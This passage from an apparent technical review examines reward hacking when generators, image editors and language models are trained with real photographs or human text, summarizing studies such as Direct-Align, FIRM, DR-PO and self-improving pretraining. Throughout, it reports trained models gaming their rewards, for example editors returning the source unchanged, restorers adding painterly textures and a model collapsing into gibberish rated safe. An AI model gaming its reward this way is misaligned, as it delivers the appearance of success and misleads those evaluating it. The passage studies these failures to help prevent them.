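There is good reason to doubt that starting from a real photograph is enough to prevent reward hacking. An *adversarial example* is an input altered slightly so that a neural network misjudges it, and it usually starts as a real photograph. Making one involves computing the gradient of the network's output and moving every pixel a little in the direction that increases the error. Each change can be too small to see because the effects of many changes add up. A color picture of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 color values. If shifting each by one brightness level raises the score by two millionths of a point, shifting them all raises it by about 1.6 points.

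Direct-Align calculates the same kind of gradient at a picture that is nearly the source image, and uses it to change the model's weights. Because all images share those weights, the model is unlikely to learn a pattern of pixels that inflates the score of one photograph. It can much more easily learn a change that raises the score of most photographs, such as smoother skin or stronger color.

Chang, Kim and Ye (2025), in *Training-Free Reward-Guided Image Editing via Trajectory Optimal Control*, tested how much of this problem comes from the route that the optimization takes. They edited individual pictures to raise a reward, without training the generator. The simplest method, *gradient ascent*, adds the reward's gradient directly to the pixels. Their own method first reconstructs a path from a noisy version of the source picture to the picture itself, using the diffusion model Stable Diffusion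 1.5. It then adds a small push uₜ at each step of the path and minimizes

½ ∫ ‖uₜ‖² dt − r(final picture)

The first term keeps the pushes small, and the second raises the reward. The method passes the reward's gradient backward along the path, updates the pushes and runs the path again. Every change therefore passes through the model's denoising steps, which tend to produce natural-looking images.

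Chang and colleagues used 300 images for each task. The table gives the reward they optimized, another score they didn't optimize, and LPIPS, which measures perceptual distance from the source picture.

| Task | Method | Optimized reward | Held-out score | Distance from source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise human preference, starting from generated pictures | None | ImageReward 0.15 | HPSv2 0.239 | 0 |
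| | Gradient ascent | 1.91 | 0.225 | 0.147 |
| | Through the diffusion model | 1.89 | 0.253 | 0.172 |
| Change a face to fit a text, starting from photographs | None | CLIP 0.176 | ImageReward −0.24 | 0 |
| | Gradient ascent | 0.357 | −0.23 | 0.125 |
| | Through the diffusion model | 0.344 | 0.10 | 0.225 |
| Change the object class, starting from photographs | None | Class score 4.9 | CLIP 0.145 | 0 |
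| | Gradient ascent | 24.9 | 0.191 | 0.225 |
| | Through the diffusion model | 23.4 | 0.194 | 0.225 |

In the face task, gradient ascent doubled the CLIP score of real photographs but barely changed ImageReward, which also measures whether the picture fits the text. Optimizing through the diffusion model gave a similar CLIP score and clearly improved ImageReward. The gradient ascent pictures were more heavily hacked even though they stayed closer to the source photographs, so distance from a photograph is a poor measure of reward hacking.

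The object-class task also starts from photographs, but gradient ascent worked almost as well as the other method. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the scorer, a classifier trained to resist adversarial examples. The comparison isn't controlled, because the photographs and the task also differed, but it suggests that gradient ascent from photographs can be fairly safe with a robust scorer and can still fool an ordinary one.

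Ratings from 42 people support the held-out scores. On a five-point scale, gradient ascent scored 2.53 for image quality and 3.37 for faithfulness to the source, compared with 3.36 and 3.60 for optimization through the diffusion model. But Chang and colleagues changed one picture at a time and kept the generator's weights fixed. Reward training changes those weights, and so alters what the generator has learned about how natural images look. This protection may therefore weaken as training continues.

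In *RewardFlow*, Susladkar, Jang and colleagues (2026) also edit a noised source image by following reward gradients. They add a penalty that pulls the result back toward the source, rather than relying on the real starting image alone, because strong rewards can otherwise cause drift, distorted layouts and reward hacking.

### The same problem outside image generation

*Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) studies a similar problem in engineering and biology. A researcher has a fixed set of designs, such as proteins or robot bodies, with a measured value for each. The usual approach is to train a network to predict a design's value, then change the design by gradient ascent to raise the prediction. The network can greatly overestimate designs unlike those it was trained on, so the search can end on a design with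 a high predicted value but a low real one.

They tested this on seven tasks by generating 128 designs with each method and recording the true value of the best one. On one robot-body task, plain gradient ascent reached only 0.293, while the best design in the dataset scored 0.565. On the other robot-body task, gradient ascent fell slightly short of the dataset's best, with 0.874 against 0.884. It beat the best existing design on the other five tasks, and on one of them, a DNA-design task, it more than doubled the value, from 0.439 to 0.977. The risk of false optima therefore depends on the scorer and the task, and gradient ascent from good data often works.

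Their solution, a *conservative objective model*, changes the scorer. During training, it takes designs from the dataset and runs 50 steps of gradient ascent from each to find inputs that the network may overrate. The training loss is

½ · average (prediction − measured value)² + α · (average prediction on the altered designs − average prediction on the dataset)

The first part keeps predictions accurate on the data. The second lowers them on the altered designs and raises them on the originals. A larger α makes the predictions more conservative, and if α is too large, the search can't leave the dataset at all. Trabucco and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions and with a large enough α, the predictions for designs found this way don't, on average, exceed the true values.

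The final search starts from the best design in the dataset and also takes 50 steps, so it stays in the region where training has made the network's scores conservative. This was the only method to improve on the best existing design in all seven tasks. Its normalized average score was 0.985, compared with 0.750 for plain gradient ascent. Real data helped locate the network's scoring mistakes, which training then corrected. An image developer could do something similar by altering photographs to raise a reward, then training the reward model to score the altered versions lower.

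### Photographs may be unfamiliar to the reward model

Starting from a photograph could make the reward less reliable, because older reward models were trained on preference datasets with few or no photographs. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui et al., 2025) compares six of these datasets and reports that the ones used to train ImageReward, PickScore and MPS contain no real images. The dataset used to train HPSv2 has about 28,000 real images out of 458,000, which the paper describes as low quality.

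Grain, clutter and uneven light are normal in a photograph, but in a generated picture they may be signs that the generation failed. A scorer trained mostly on generated pictures could therefore push a photograph toward the smooth, tidy look of a successful generation. It might score a picture from a familiar generator more accurately, even though that picture is less realistic.

HPSv3 was an attempt to close this gap. Ma and colleagues collected about 5 million images from the internet, filtered them with a model trained to judge aesthetic quality, and kept 57,759. A vision-language model wrote a caption for each, and image generators produced pictures from the captions. Between 9 and 19 annotators then compared each pair of images, some of which paired a photograph with a generated picture. The photographs were meant to represent the highest quality in the dataset.

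On the new test set, HPSv3 predicted human choices correctly 76.9% of the time, compared with 65.3% for HPSv2 and 65.6% for PickScore. The photographs may explain only part of this improvement. They make up about 5% of the dataset, which also added pictures from newer generators and choices by users of the image generator Midjourney. HPSv3 also uses a larger vision-language model as its base. Under the same training conditions, a version built on CLIP reached 63.5%, while the larger base reached only 66.6% when trained on the older HPSv2 data. The new data and the larger base therefore both mattered, but Ma and colleagues didn't train a version without the photographs, so the photographs' separate effect is unknown.

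They also used four scorers to train Stable Diffusion 1.4 with DanceGRPO for 300 iterations. The model trained on HPSv2 added meaningless accessories and spots of light, and the one trained on HPSv3 did so much less. This evidence also consists only of sample pictures, and the models were compared after the same number of iterations rather than at the same reward. It does illustrate another way real data can help, since the photographs were used to train the reward model while the generator still learned from its own rollouts. HPSv3 does not always prevent reward hacking, which also appeared in the HPSv3 run that *DiT-Reward* used for comparison.

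A reward model trained on photographs can still score them unfairly. *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* (2025) tested HPSv3 on photographs from professional photography sites with probably deliberate effects such as motion blur and grain. HPSv3 scored them well below clean generated pictures that lacked the effect, even when the prompt asked for it. This may be partly because Ma and colleagues kept only photographs with high aesthetic scores for HPSv3's training data. Training a generator from a grainy photograph with this reward could teach it to remove the grain.

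Other biases come from the human judgments. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 people to rank faces in groups of four. The participants believed all the faces were generated, but half were real photographs. Even between two real photographs, people tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive, including when the instructions asked only about image quality.

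The reward models show the same bias. Mannering and colleagues took 100 face photographs and used another model to vary 40 attributes one at a time, such as hair color, age and attractiveness. Attractiveness correlated most strongly with the scores from PickScore (0.64), HPSv2.1 (0.68), MPS (0.49) and HPSv3 (0.52). HPSv3 showed the bias despite its training on photographs. A generator trained from real portraits could therefore raise its reward by making every face more attractive. The pictures could remain photorealistic, so neither a diffusion model's preference for natural images nor a rating for realism would penalize the change.

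## Training image editors by reinforcement learning on real source images

An image editor takes a picture and an instruction, such as "make the car red", and generates a new picture. When developers train an editor by reinforcement learning, every round starts from an outside image, often a photograph, but the reward model scores pictures the policy has just generated. The policy can repaint the whole picture or leave it unchanged, so it has much more freedom than in Direct-Align, where most of each scored picture came from the source image.

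The reward therefore has to measure both *execution*, which is how well the new picture carries out the instruction, and *consistency*, which is how well it preserves everything else. Rewarding consistency lets the policy exploit the reward by returning the source almost unchanged, which isn't possible when a model generates pictures from text alone.

### How the training works

*UniWorld-V2* (Li, Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Edit-R1, which follows much the same loop as GRPO. The policy generates a group of edits from a source picture and an instruction. A multimodal language model compares each edit with the source and the instruction, then grades it from 0 to 5. The update makes edits with above-average grades more likely.

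The reward is the average of the possible grades, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. If the judge puts 70% on a 4 and 30% on a 5, the edit gets 4.3. This average agreed with human preferences on 74.7% of pairs of edits, compared with 60.8% for a single written grade. Edit-R1 also discards groups in which nearly all the edits get similar high grades, because the differences between them are mostly noise.

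The training set contained 27,572 examples, some with pictures from LAION, a large collection of web images. It needed no finished edits because the policy generated them, so the training was on-policy even though the source pictures were fixed in advance.

Edit-R1 raised FLUX.1 Kontext's score from 6.00 to 6.74 and Qwen-Image-Edit's from 7.54 to 7.76 on GEdit-Bench, where a multimodal model grades edits out of 10. People in a user study also preferred the trained FLUX.1 Kontext to the original for both following instructions and image quality.

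### Returning the source unchanged

An image editor can easily learn to copy its source image during reinforcement learning. *UniWorld-V2* notes that editors trained only on example edits already tend to ignore complex instructions and reproduce the input. A KL penalty does little to discourage an output that the reference model often produces. The policy can also move toward copying by making its edits gradually fainter.

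In *Trust Your Critic*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present FIRM, a set of reward models and training methods for image editing and generation. Their editing scorer grades execution and consistency separately, and they rescale both grades to run from 0 to 1. They first trained Qwen-Image-Edit on an equally weighted sum of the two. The editor learned to hack this reward by outputting pictures nearly identical to the input, because raising consistency was much easier than improving execution.

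They then gave execution a weight of 0.6 and consistency 0.4, which helped but didn't remove the shortcut. Finally, they adopted a product, with E for execution and C for consistency:

R = E × (0.6 + 0.4C)

Some invented outputs show how the three formulas differ:

| Output | E | C | 0.5E + 0.5C | 0.6E + 0.4C | E × (0.6 + 0.4C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Weak edit | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
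| Moderate edit | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Partial edit that preserves the rest | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Full edit that changes everything else | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

With equal weights, a copy beats every edit for which E + C is less than 1, including the moderate edit. With the new weights, the moderate edit beats the copy, but the copy still beats the weak edit and any other edit for which E is less than two-thirds of 1 − C. Under the product, a copy scores zero, and extra consistency adds little to the score until the editor has carried out some of the instruction.

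The product has the opposite weakness. It gives 0.60 to a picture that carries out the instruction but loses everything else, and only 0.50 to a half-finished edit that preserves the rest perfectly. Both sums rank these two outputs in the opposite order. The product therefore creates more incentive than either sum for a policy to sacrifice the source image when an instruction is difficult.

The product worked well in practice. These are the GEdit-Bench results after 150 training steps, all with the same scorer. The semantic score measures whether the edit does what the user asked without unnecessary changes.

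| Reward | Semantic score | Picture quality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original editor) | 8.15 | 7.86 | 7.54 |
| 0.5E + 0.5C | 0.94 | 8.71 | 1.06 |
| 0.6E + 0.4C | 6.78 | 8.25 | 6.51 |
| E × (0.6 + 0.4C) | 8.25 | 8.20 | 7.84 |

The editor that learned to copy its source images had the highest picture quality of the four, presumably because unedited ones look good. Ranking the editors on realism or visual appeal alone would have put it first.

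Copying also differs from the exploits in earlier sections, such as over-saturated color, because it doesn't require the scorer to make a mistake. A copy is consistent with the source, and a scorer can correctly give it no credit for execution. The problem is how the formula combines the two grades, so a more accurate scorer wouldn't fix it. When Zhao and colleagues replaced their specialized scorer with the general-purpose model Qwen3-VL-8B, apparently keeping the product, the editor still reached 7.69. With the specialized scorer and an equally weighted sum, it reached 1.06.

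One result from Zhao and colleagues conflicts with *UniWorld-V2*. When they trained Qwen-Image-Edit using an Edit-R1 reward with a 32-billion-parameter judge, its score fell to 4.06. *UniWorld-V2* reports a rise to 7.76 for the same editor with a judge of that size. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop to noisy grades, but their run also used different training data and only about 2,400 examples, so the outcome may depend heavily on the training setup.

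### Similarity scores that reward copying

Copying can also occur when the reward compares only part of the picture. In *ProductConsistency* (2026), Khanna, Yadav and Singh trained Qwen-Image-Edit to place products in new scenes for advertisements without altering their shape, logo or printed text. One of their rewards was the similarity between the product cut out of the source picture and the product cut out of the edited one. The editor learned to reproduce the input picture, in which the product matches perfectly, even though this reward ignored the background.

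Khanna and colleagues compared this reward with two others under the same training settings: EditReward, a general scorer for edits, and *cyclic consistency*. For cyclic consistency, a multimodal model describes the product in the edited picture, and the reward measures how closely this matches the original product description. GPT-5.1 graded the results out of 10, and its aesthetics grade also covered whether the edit followed the instruction.

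| Reward | Image similarity of the product (DINO) | Product consistency | Aesthetics and instruction | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original editor) | 0.708 | 8.46 | 8.25 | 8.10 |
| EditReward | 0.781 | 8.76 | 8.31 | 8.68 |
| Similarity of cutouts | 0.880 | 9.09 | 5.39 | 7.90 |
| Cyclic consistency | 0.799 | 8.89 | 8.34 | 8.71 |

The editor trained on cutouts also had the fewest errors in printed text. It came first on five of the seven measures that Khanna and colleagues report, even though its pictures were unusable as advertisements. A second judge of product consistency, GPT-5.1, didn't expose the problem because it also gave the copies its highest grade for consistency. Only a measure that took the instruction into account revealed the problem.

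The cyclic reward doesn't penalize copying, since a copied product would also fit the original description. It probably works because it gives copying little advantage. A bottle on a bathroom shelf can fit the description as well as the same bottle in the source picture, whereas the similarity between the cutouts falls with every change of angle or lighting. The editor also started from a version that already followed instructions, so training put little pressure on it to stop following them.

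All the product pictures in this experiment came from an image generator, GPT-Image-1, so copying doesn't depend on the source being a real photograph. It can raise the reward whenever the reward compares the output with a source, real or generated.

### Drifting away from the source

With a weak judge of 3 billion parameters, Edit-R1 led to the opposite exploit, and the trained editor's pictures departed noticeably from the source. A 7-billion-parameter judge reduced the problem, and a 32-billion-parameter judge led to slightly better benchmark results (7.74 versus 7.66). *UniWorld-V2* links the hacking to a rapid fall in reward variation, which leaves the policy with little to learn from. The evidence for this link is only a correlation, and rewards can also become similar because most edits are good.

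Judging consistency is hard because the scorer has to detect small changes and determine whether the instruction called for them. In *PreserveReward*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain that a scorer that misses a changed logo or texture lets the editor make unrequested changes, while one that penalizes intended changes pushes the editor toward copying the source. To address these errors, they train a scorer with help from two versions of itself that are given extra evidence. One gets matching close-ups of the source and the edit, and the other gets the close-ups and the full pictures.

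Large general-purpose models still often misjudge image edits. *EditScore* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 3,072 human preferences between edits. Qwen2.5-VL with 72 billion parameters chose the more consistent edit in only 43.5% of the pairs compared on consistency, with ties counted as errors. On the same benchmark, Li and colleagues measured an average of 60.0% for the newer Qwen3.5 with 397 billion parameters. EditScore's own 7-billion-parameter scorer reached 72.0% when it averaged four gradings of each edit.

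EditScore also uses multiplication to prevent one strong grade from hiding a weak one. Its reward is a geometric mean:

S = √(semantic consistency × perceptual quality)

The reward here is the geometric mean of image quality and semantic consistency, which covers both following the instruction and preserving the source. A perfect-looking picture with no semantic consistency gets 0, while an ordinary average would give it 0.5. But the square root magnifies small scoring errors near zero. If the scorer gives an unchanged copy of the source 0.04 for semantic consistency and 1 for quality, the copy's reward is 0.20. FIRM's product would give only 0.04 to a copy graded 0.04 for execution and 1 for consistency. The geometric mean also penalizes copying only if the scorer gives the copy a low semantic consistency score.

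Luo and colleagues used this reward to train the editor OmniGen2, along with the standard KL penalty. Their main comparison varied the scorer:

| Scorer used as the reward | Semantic score | Picture quality | Overall on GEdit-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original editor) | 6.72 | 7.20 | 6.28 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6.87 | 6.86 | 6.22 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 6.89 | 7.21 | 6.42 |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.24 | 7.41 | 6.73 |
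| EditScore-7B | 7.20 | 7.46 | 6.68 |
| EditScore on Qwen3-VL-8B | 7.27 | 7.77 | 6.89 |

Every run started from the same kind of source picture, but a better scorer clearly helped. Training against the small general-purpose model left the editor slightly worse overall than before training. The gains from EditScore may be somewhat inflated, because it was trained on GPT-4.1's grades and Luo and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 to judge edits.

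Their results on another benchmark, EmuEdit, are harder to interpret. Training with EditScore-7B raised two measures of similarity to the source, from 0.876 to 0.900 and from 0.822 to 0.870. A measure of how well the picture fits a description of the desired edit barely changed, from 0.309 to 0.310. Either better preservation of the source or smaller edits could produce this pattern. Wholesale copying is unlikely, since it would have lowered OmniGen2's semantic score on GEdit-Bench, which instead rose.

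### Using rewards designed for image generation

One way to avoid the problems with consistency grades is to train without them. In *Can We Perform Online RL for Image Editing without Editing Rewards?*, Ma, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained FLUX.1 Kontext with HPSv3 and RealGen, two rewards designed for text-to-image generation. Such rewards usually score an image against a caption, so an instruction like "make the car red" isn't enough. Their method, Lever-Edit, first trains a captioner to read the source image and the instruction and describe the desired result, such as "a red car outside a brick house". The rewards then score the edit against that description.

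Copying the source image earns less reward because an unchanged blue car doesn't fit this caption. But a different red car outside a different brick house would fit it perfectly. The paper acknowledges that a caption can't fully specify the identity of a person or object, or ensure that the source is preserved pixel by pixel.

Training raised the editor's HPSv3 score from 5.27 to 14.98, but its overall score on GEdit-Bench only from 5.763 to 5.788. On the paper's own set of 1,880 difficult edits, its EditScore grades rose from 0.631 to 0.704 for execution and from 0.873 to 0.926 for consistency. The editor therefore improved on some measures that training didn't optimize, but by much less than it did on HPSv3.

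Some of the apparent gain may come from the captions. SigLIP, a separate measure of how well picture and text match, rose from 0.0769 with the original instruction to 0.0788 with Lever-Edit's caption. The untrained editor's pictures already scored 0.0784 with those captions, so about four-fifths of the gain came from changing the text. The new text could also explain much of the gain in HPSv3, especially since the captioner had learned to write captions that score highly on the generation rewards.

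### Painterly faces in photo restoration

*Blind face restoration* turns a blurred, noisy or compressed photograph of a face into a clear one without information about what damaged it. Developers create training examples by damaging good photographs, so the correct output for each input is the original, real photograph. A model earns little reward for copying the input because the damage is visible, but it can still exploit the reward in other ways.

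In *DiffusionReward*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two restoration models by passing a reward's gradient back through the last denoising step. Their reward model was HPSv2 trained further on comparisons of faces, with the original photograph always ranked above any restoration. It picked the image people preferred in 87.8% of 360 test pairs, compared with 63.1% for HPSv2, but it still had exploitable flaws. In severe cases, all the restored faces took on the same painterly look, and in others they had repeated skin patterns or acne-like blemishes.

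Wu and colleagues added three constraints:

- A *structural loss* compares the restored face with the original photograph. It covers perceptual features and coarse structure, and leaves fine detail freer to change.
- A *weight penalty* keeps the model's parameters close to their starting values.
- A *changing reward model* learns from the policy's latest outputs. After every ten training steps, it learns to score the original photographs above the newest restorations.

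The results for DiffBIR, one of the two restoration models, show the effect of each addition. Landmark error measures how far facial features are from their correct positions, so lower is better.

| Training | Landmark error | Image quality (MUSIQ) | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.27 | 74.46 | 5.79 |
| Structural loss and weight penalty | 1.96 | 54.70 | 5.66 |
| Both, with a fixed reward model | 1.88 | 71.12 | 5.61 |
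| Both, with a changing reward model | 1.86 | 74.82 | 5.85 |

Without a reward, the constraints improved the position of facial features but made the faces too smooth. A fixed reward model restored detail but also produced the acne-like marks, even though the structural loss compared every restoration with its real original. The marks may have survived because they are fine details, which the structural loss controls less tightly. Updating the reward model removed them. Image quality improved similarly for the second restoration model, from 69.97 with the fixed reward model to 75.24 with the updated one.

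All three trained versions used real photographs, both as the source of the damaged inputs and as targets for the structural loss. The photographs protected most against hacking when they were also used to correct the reward model, much as the altered designs were in Trabucco and colleagues' experiments. The evidence that the marks disappeared consists of sample pictures, but the automatic scores support the same conclusion.

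Most of the same researchers later applied GRPO to the task. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LRPO*, found that reinforcement learning on its own produced faces that differed significantly from the originals. They replaced the usual KL penalty with

−log π(x*ₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c)

where c is the damaged photograph, xₜ is the partly denoised picture that the policy has reached, and x*ₜ₋₁ is the original photograph with the amount of noise appropriate to the next step. The penalty is large when the policy is unlikely to move from its own unfinished picture toward the real one. It applies only in the last denoising steps, where the model fills in fine detail. This gives the policy a real target even where its own output has already gone wrong, but it requires a correct answer for every input. An instruction such as "make the car red" usually has no such photograph.

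### Editing compared with generation from scratch

None of these studies compares editing with generation from scratch under the same reward. Zhao and colleagues come closest, because they trained both an editor and a text-to-image generator and found reward hacking in each. When they rewarded the generator only for following instructions, it responded to short prompts by drawing black shadows of the requested objects. They fixed this by multiplying the grade for following instructions by 0.4 + 0.6 × picture quality. But the two models, their rewards and the length of training all differed, so the results don't show whether source pictures made hacking more or less likely.

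Researchers could use Lever-Edit's captions to make the comparison. OmniGen2 can both edit pictures and generate them from text, so they could train it twice with the same captions and HPSv3 reward, providing source photographs in only one run. A third run with generated source pictures would test whether it matters that the photographs are real. They would need to compare the models at equal HPSv3 scores and measure execution separately to detect copying.

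## Continuing human-written text from the middle

A developer can give a language model the first part of a human-written text and reward it for how well it writes the rest. Starting partway through the text is a *reset*, which *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) defines as going back to an earlier state and sampling a new continuation from there. A language model's state is only the prompt and the text so far, so a reset only requires feeding both back in. A robot would have to return itself and its surroundings to their earlier positions.

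Conservative policy iteration, an algorithm from 2002, already used this idea. It restarts from random points in the policy's own behavior to learn which actions would have worked better. When several continuations share an opening, any difference in their rewards must come from what follows it.

Resets can start from a model's own output instead of real data. Samanta and colleagues have a model find the first mistake in its own failed reasoning, go back to just before it and try again. When the opening is human-written, the model still generates the continuation.

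### Dataset Reset Policy Optimization

Chang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF*, brought resets from a dataset into training on human preferences. Their algorithm, DR-PO, works as follows:

1. Train a reward model on pairs of outputs that people have compared.
2. Pick a text at random from a dataset and cut it at a random point.
3. Give the policy the prompt and the text before the cut, and let it write the rest.
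4. Score the result with the reward model, and subtract a KL penalty for departing from the reference model.
5. Update the policy with PPO, using only the tokens it wrote, and repeat.

Ordinary PPO is the special case in which every cut falls at the very beginning.

Chang and colleagues prove that DR-PO can do about as well as any policy that the data cover. Let V be a policy's average true reward, π̂ the trained policy and μ the policy to match. In simplified form, the guarantee is

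V(μ) − V(π̂) ≤ (√C₁ + √C₂) · ε_reward + 2H√C₃ · ε_value + optimization error

Here ε_reward reflects the reward model's error, which shrinks with more human comparisons, and ε_value is the error in predicting the reward from a partial text, which shrinks with more rollouts. H is the maximum length. C₁ measures coverage as the largest ratio, over all outputs, of an output's probability under μ to its probability under the policy that produced the data. C₂ is the same kind of ratio for whole outputs from any policy that the KL penalty allows, and C₃ is the same kind of ratio for partial texts and their next tokens.

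The guarantee limits reward hacking because it concerns the true reward. This protection comes from the first term, which depends on an accurate reward model and a KL penalty strong enough to keep C₂ small. Resets matter mainly for the second term, because they let the policy practice from partial texts that a good policy would reach. Chang and colleagues also credit the KL penalty, rather than the resets, with preventing over-optimization.

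The coverage condition is demanding for text. Suppose μ is twice as likely as the data's source to choose each token of one 50-token summary. C₁ is then at least 2⁵⁰, and the bound multiplies the reward model's error by at least about 34 million. Chang and colleagues note that the condition can be relaxed, but as stated the guarantee is of little use for a realistic summary.

The theory also assumes that the texts come from the reference model, a version of the policy fine-tuned on examples, so it doesn't cover real data. The summarization experiments reset to human-written summaries instead.

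In those experiments, Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, learned to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4 then compared its summaries with human ones for 600 posts. These are averages over three runs:

| Training | Reward model score | KL from the reference model | Preferred to the human summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on human summaries (reference model) | −0.51 | 0 | 31.6% |
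| DPO | Not reported | 37.3 | 52.6% |
| PPO | 1.17 | 16.3 | 62.3% |
| DR-PO | 1.52 | 16.8 | 70.2% |

DR-PO raised both the proxy reward and the win rate judged by GPT-4, at almost the same distance from the reference model as PPO, so it showed no sign of reward hacking at that point. But Chang and colleagues didn't test for over-optimization, which would have required training until the win rate fell or comparing the methods at the same reward score.

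The test of how many rollouts should start from a reset comes closest to a matched comparison. Runs with 25%, 50% and 75% resets ended with nearly equal reward scores, from 1.25 to 1.28. Their win rates were 61.7%, 66.5% and 64.3%, so more human text didn't consistently give better summaries for the same proxy reward. Each win rate comes from one run and, with 600 posts, has a standard error of about 2 points. The win rate rose from 60.7% with no resets to 68.5% when every rollout used one, but the reward score also rose, from 1.14 to 1.47.

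DR-PO also outperformed PPO and DPO on other tasks. On news articles, which the policy hadn't trained on, DR-PO's summaries beat the human ones 12.0% of the time, compared with 8.5% for PPO and 6.0% for DPO. On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, DR-PO beat both methods in GPT-4's judgments, with models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. None of these experiments included resets to the reference model's own summaries, so they don't separate the effect of human text from the effect of starting in the middle.

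### What a human opening changes

During training, a human-written opening replaces the one the policy would have written. If the reward model overrates answers that begin by praising the question, the policy can't write that praise, and training can't reinforce it because updates cover only the policy's own tokens. The human opening also limits drift early in the response, since each continuation follows ordinary human prose even late in training.

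When a model continues human-written text, its incentive to exploit the reward is much the same as when it writes the whole text. Suppose a reward model adds 2 points for a good opening, 1 point for a plain ending and 3 points for a falsely confident one. The two complete texts score 3 and 5, or 1 and 3 if the opening is poor and adds nothing. GRPO gives the endings advantages of −1 and +1 in both cases, because the shared opening raises each score and the group's average by the same amount. A human opening reduces the incentive only if it changes how the reward model scores the ending.

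Continuing human-written text from the middle may also make an exploit less likely if the reference model rarely produces that exploit after ordinary human prose. But even a rare exploit can come to dominate the model's outputs when the KL penalty is weak, as in the earlier example with three types of picture.

In use, the policy has to write its own openings, and early errors can compound as it continues. If the cut points are spread evenly along a 50-token human-written summary, only about one rollout in 50 starts from the prompt alone, so training has few chances to correct a bad opening directly.

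### Self-improving pretraining

Researchers at Meta have applied the same idea to pretraining, in which a model normally learns to predict the next token in many documents. They introduced self-improving pretraining in January 2026. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin et al., 2026) presents a revised version.

The method cuts a document into a prefix and a *suffix* of 128 tokens. There are three possible sources for the continuation:

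- the original suffix
- a rewrite of it by a stronger model that has already completed its training
- one or more rollouts from the policy.

A judge, also an already trained model, scores the candidates for quality and, depending on the experiment, for safety or factual accuracy. Most runs use *online DPO*, which applies DPO to the highest- and lowest-scoring candidates from each new batch. Others use *reward-filtered likelihood training*, which makes the highest-scoring candidate more probable.

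Tan and colleagues mainly continued training a 1.4-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. In separate runs for each goal, the judge preferred the new model's continuations to the original's 86.3% of the time, the average score on factuality tests rose from 42.3 to 57.6, and the average score on safety tests rose from 76.9 to 91.1.

The quality and factuality runs used 16 rollouts as candidates and no human suffixes. The prefix came from human text, and in the factuality run the judge also checked claims against that text. The safety run added the original suffix to the 16 rollouts. Much of the reported gain therefore came from judging the policy's own outputs.

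The safety experiments show the effect of changing the candidates. Quality is the percentage of comparisons won against the original model, measured separately after ordinary and unsafe prefixes.

| Candidates | Training | Quality after ordinary text | Quality after unsafe text | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | None | 50.0 | 50.0 | 76.9 |
| Human suffix | Next-token prediction | 54.5 | 52.6 | 75.5 |
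| Rewrite | Imitation | 52.7 | 50.6 | 86.5 |
| One rollout, without a judge | Imitation | 2.0 | 0.2 | 99.5 |
| Human suffix, rewrite and one rollout | Imitation of the best | 50.1 | 51.1 | 84.6 |
| Human suffix and one rollout | Online DPO | 55.7 | 84.7 | 82.5 |
| Human suffix and 16 rollouts | Online DPO | 73.6 | 77.7 | 91.1 |
| Human suffix, rewrite and 16 rollouts | Online DPO | 72.5 | 75.4 | 88.9 |
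| 16 rollouts | Online DPO | 71.1 | 72.0 | 88.9 |

Removing the human suffix from the best run lowered quality by 2.5 points on continuations of ordinary text and 5.7 points on continuations of unsafe text. It also lowered safety by 2.2 points, while the average score on standard knowledge and reasoning tests rose slightly, from 49.1 to 49.7. Increasing the number of rollouts from one to 16 alongside the human suffix had a larger effect on ordinary text, raising quality by about 18 points. One reason the suffix had a smaller effect is that it affects an online DPO update only when it has the highest or lowest score of the 17 candidates.

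Continuations of unsafe text scored highest for quality in some runs with few rollouts, where outside text entered the training pairs more often. But this score was erratic. When the candidates included a human suffix and a rewrite, it rose from 52.3 with one rollout to 89.4 with two.

The model trained to imitate a single unjudged rollout collapsed into writing meaningless strings of words and symbols, which the safety judge rated safe 99.5% of the time. No reward guided that training, so this wasn't reward hacking, but it shows how a policy rewarded only for safety could exploit that reward. The collapse happened even though every training example began with human text. The run with 16 judged rollouts and no human suffix didn't collapse, so selection by a judge that also considered quality seems to have mattered more than having human text among the candidates.

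Subtler exploitation is harder to rule out. The 86.3% figure comes from GPT-OSS-120B, using the same prompt as the training reward, so it comes close to measuring the proxy itself. With eight rollouts, training against GPT-OSS-120B gave a win rate of 84.3%. Training against a smaller judge, fine-tuned from Llama 3.1, gave 72.1% when GPT-OSS-120B graded the results. Some of the difference may come from using GPT-OSS-120B for both training and grading. Training against the larger judge also gave better scores on standard tests with fixed answers, 51.1 against 49.6, so part of its advantage is real.

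The factuality run has a similar pattern. On unseen web text, graded with the same judge and prompt as in training, the score rose from 36.6 to 63.5. On two multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions that needs no judge, scores rose from 22.4 to 27.7 and from 35.9 to 42.5. The scales differ, but the TruthfulQA gains show that the policy learned more than how to raise the judge's scores.

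Training for one goal could harm another that the reward didn't measure. Training for safety lowered factuality from 42.3 to 38.0. Ordinary next-token training on the same collection of documents lowered it to 40.8, so the choice of documents explains only part of the decline.

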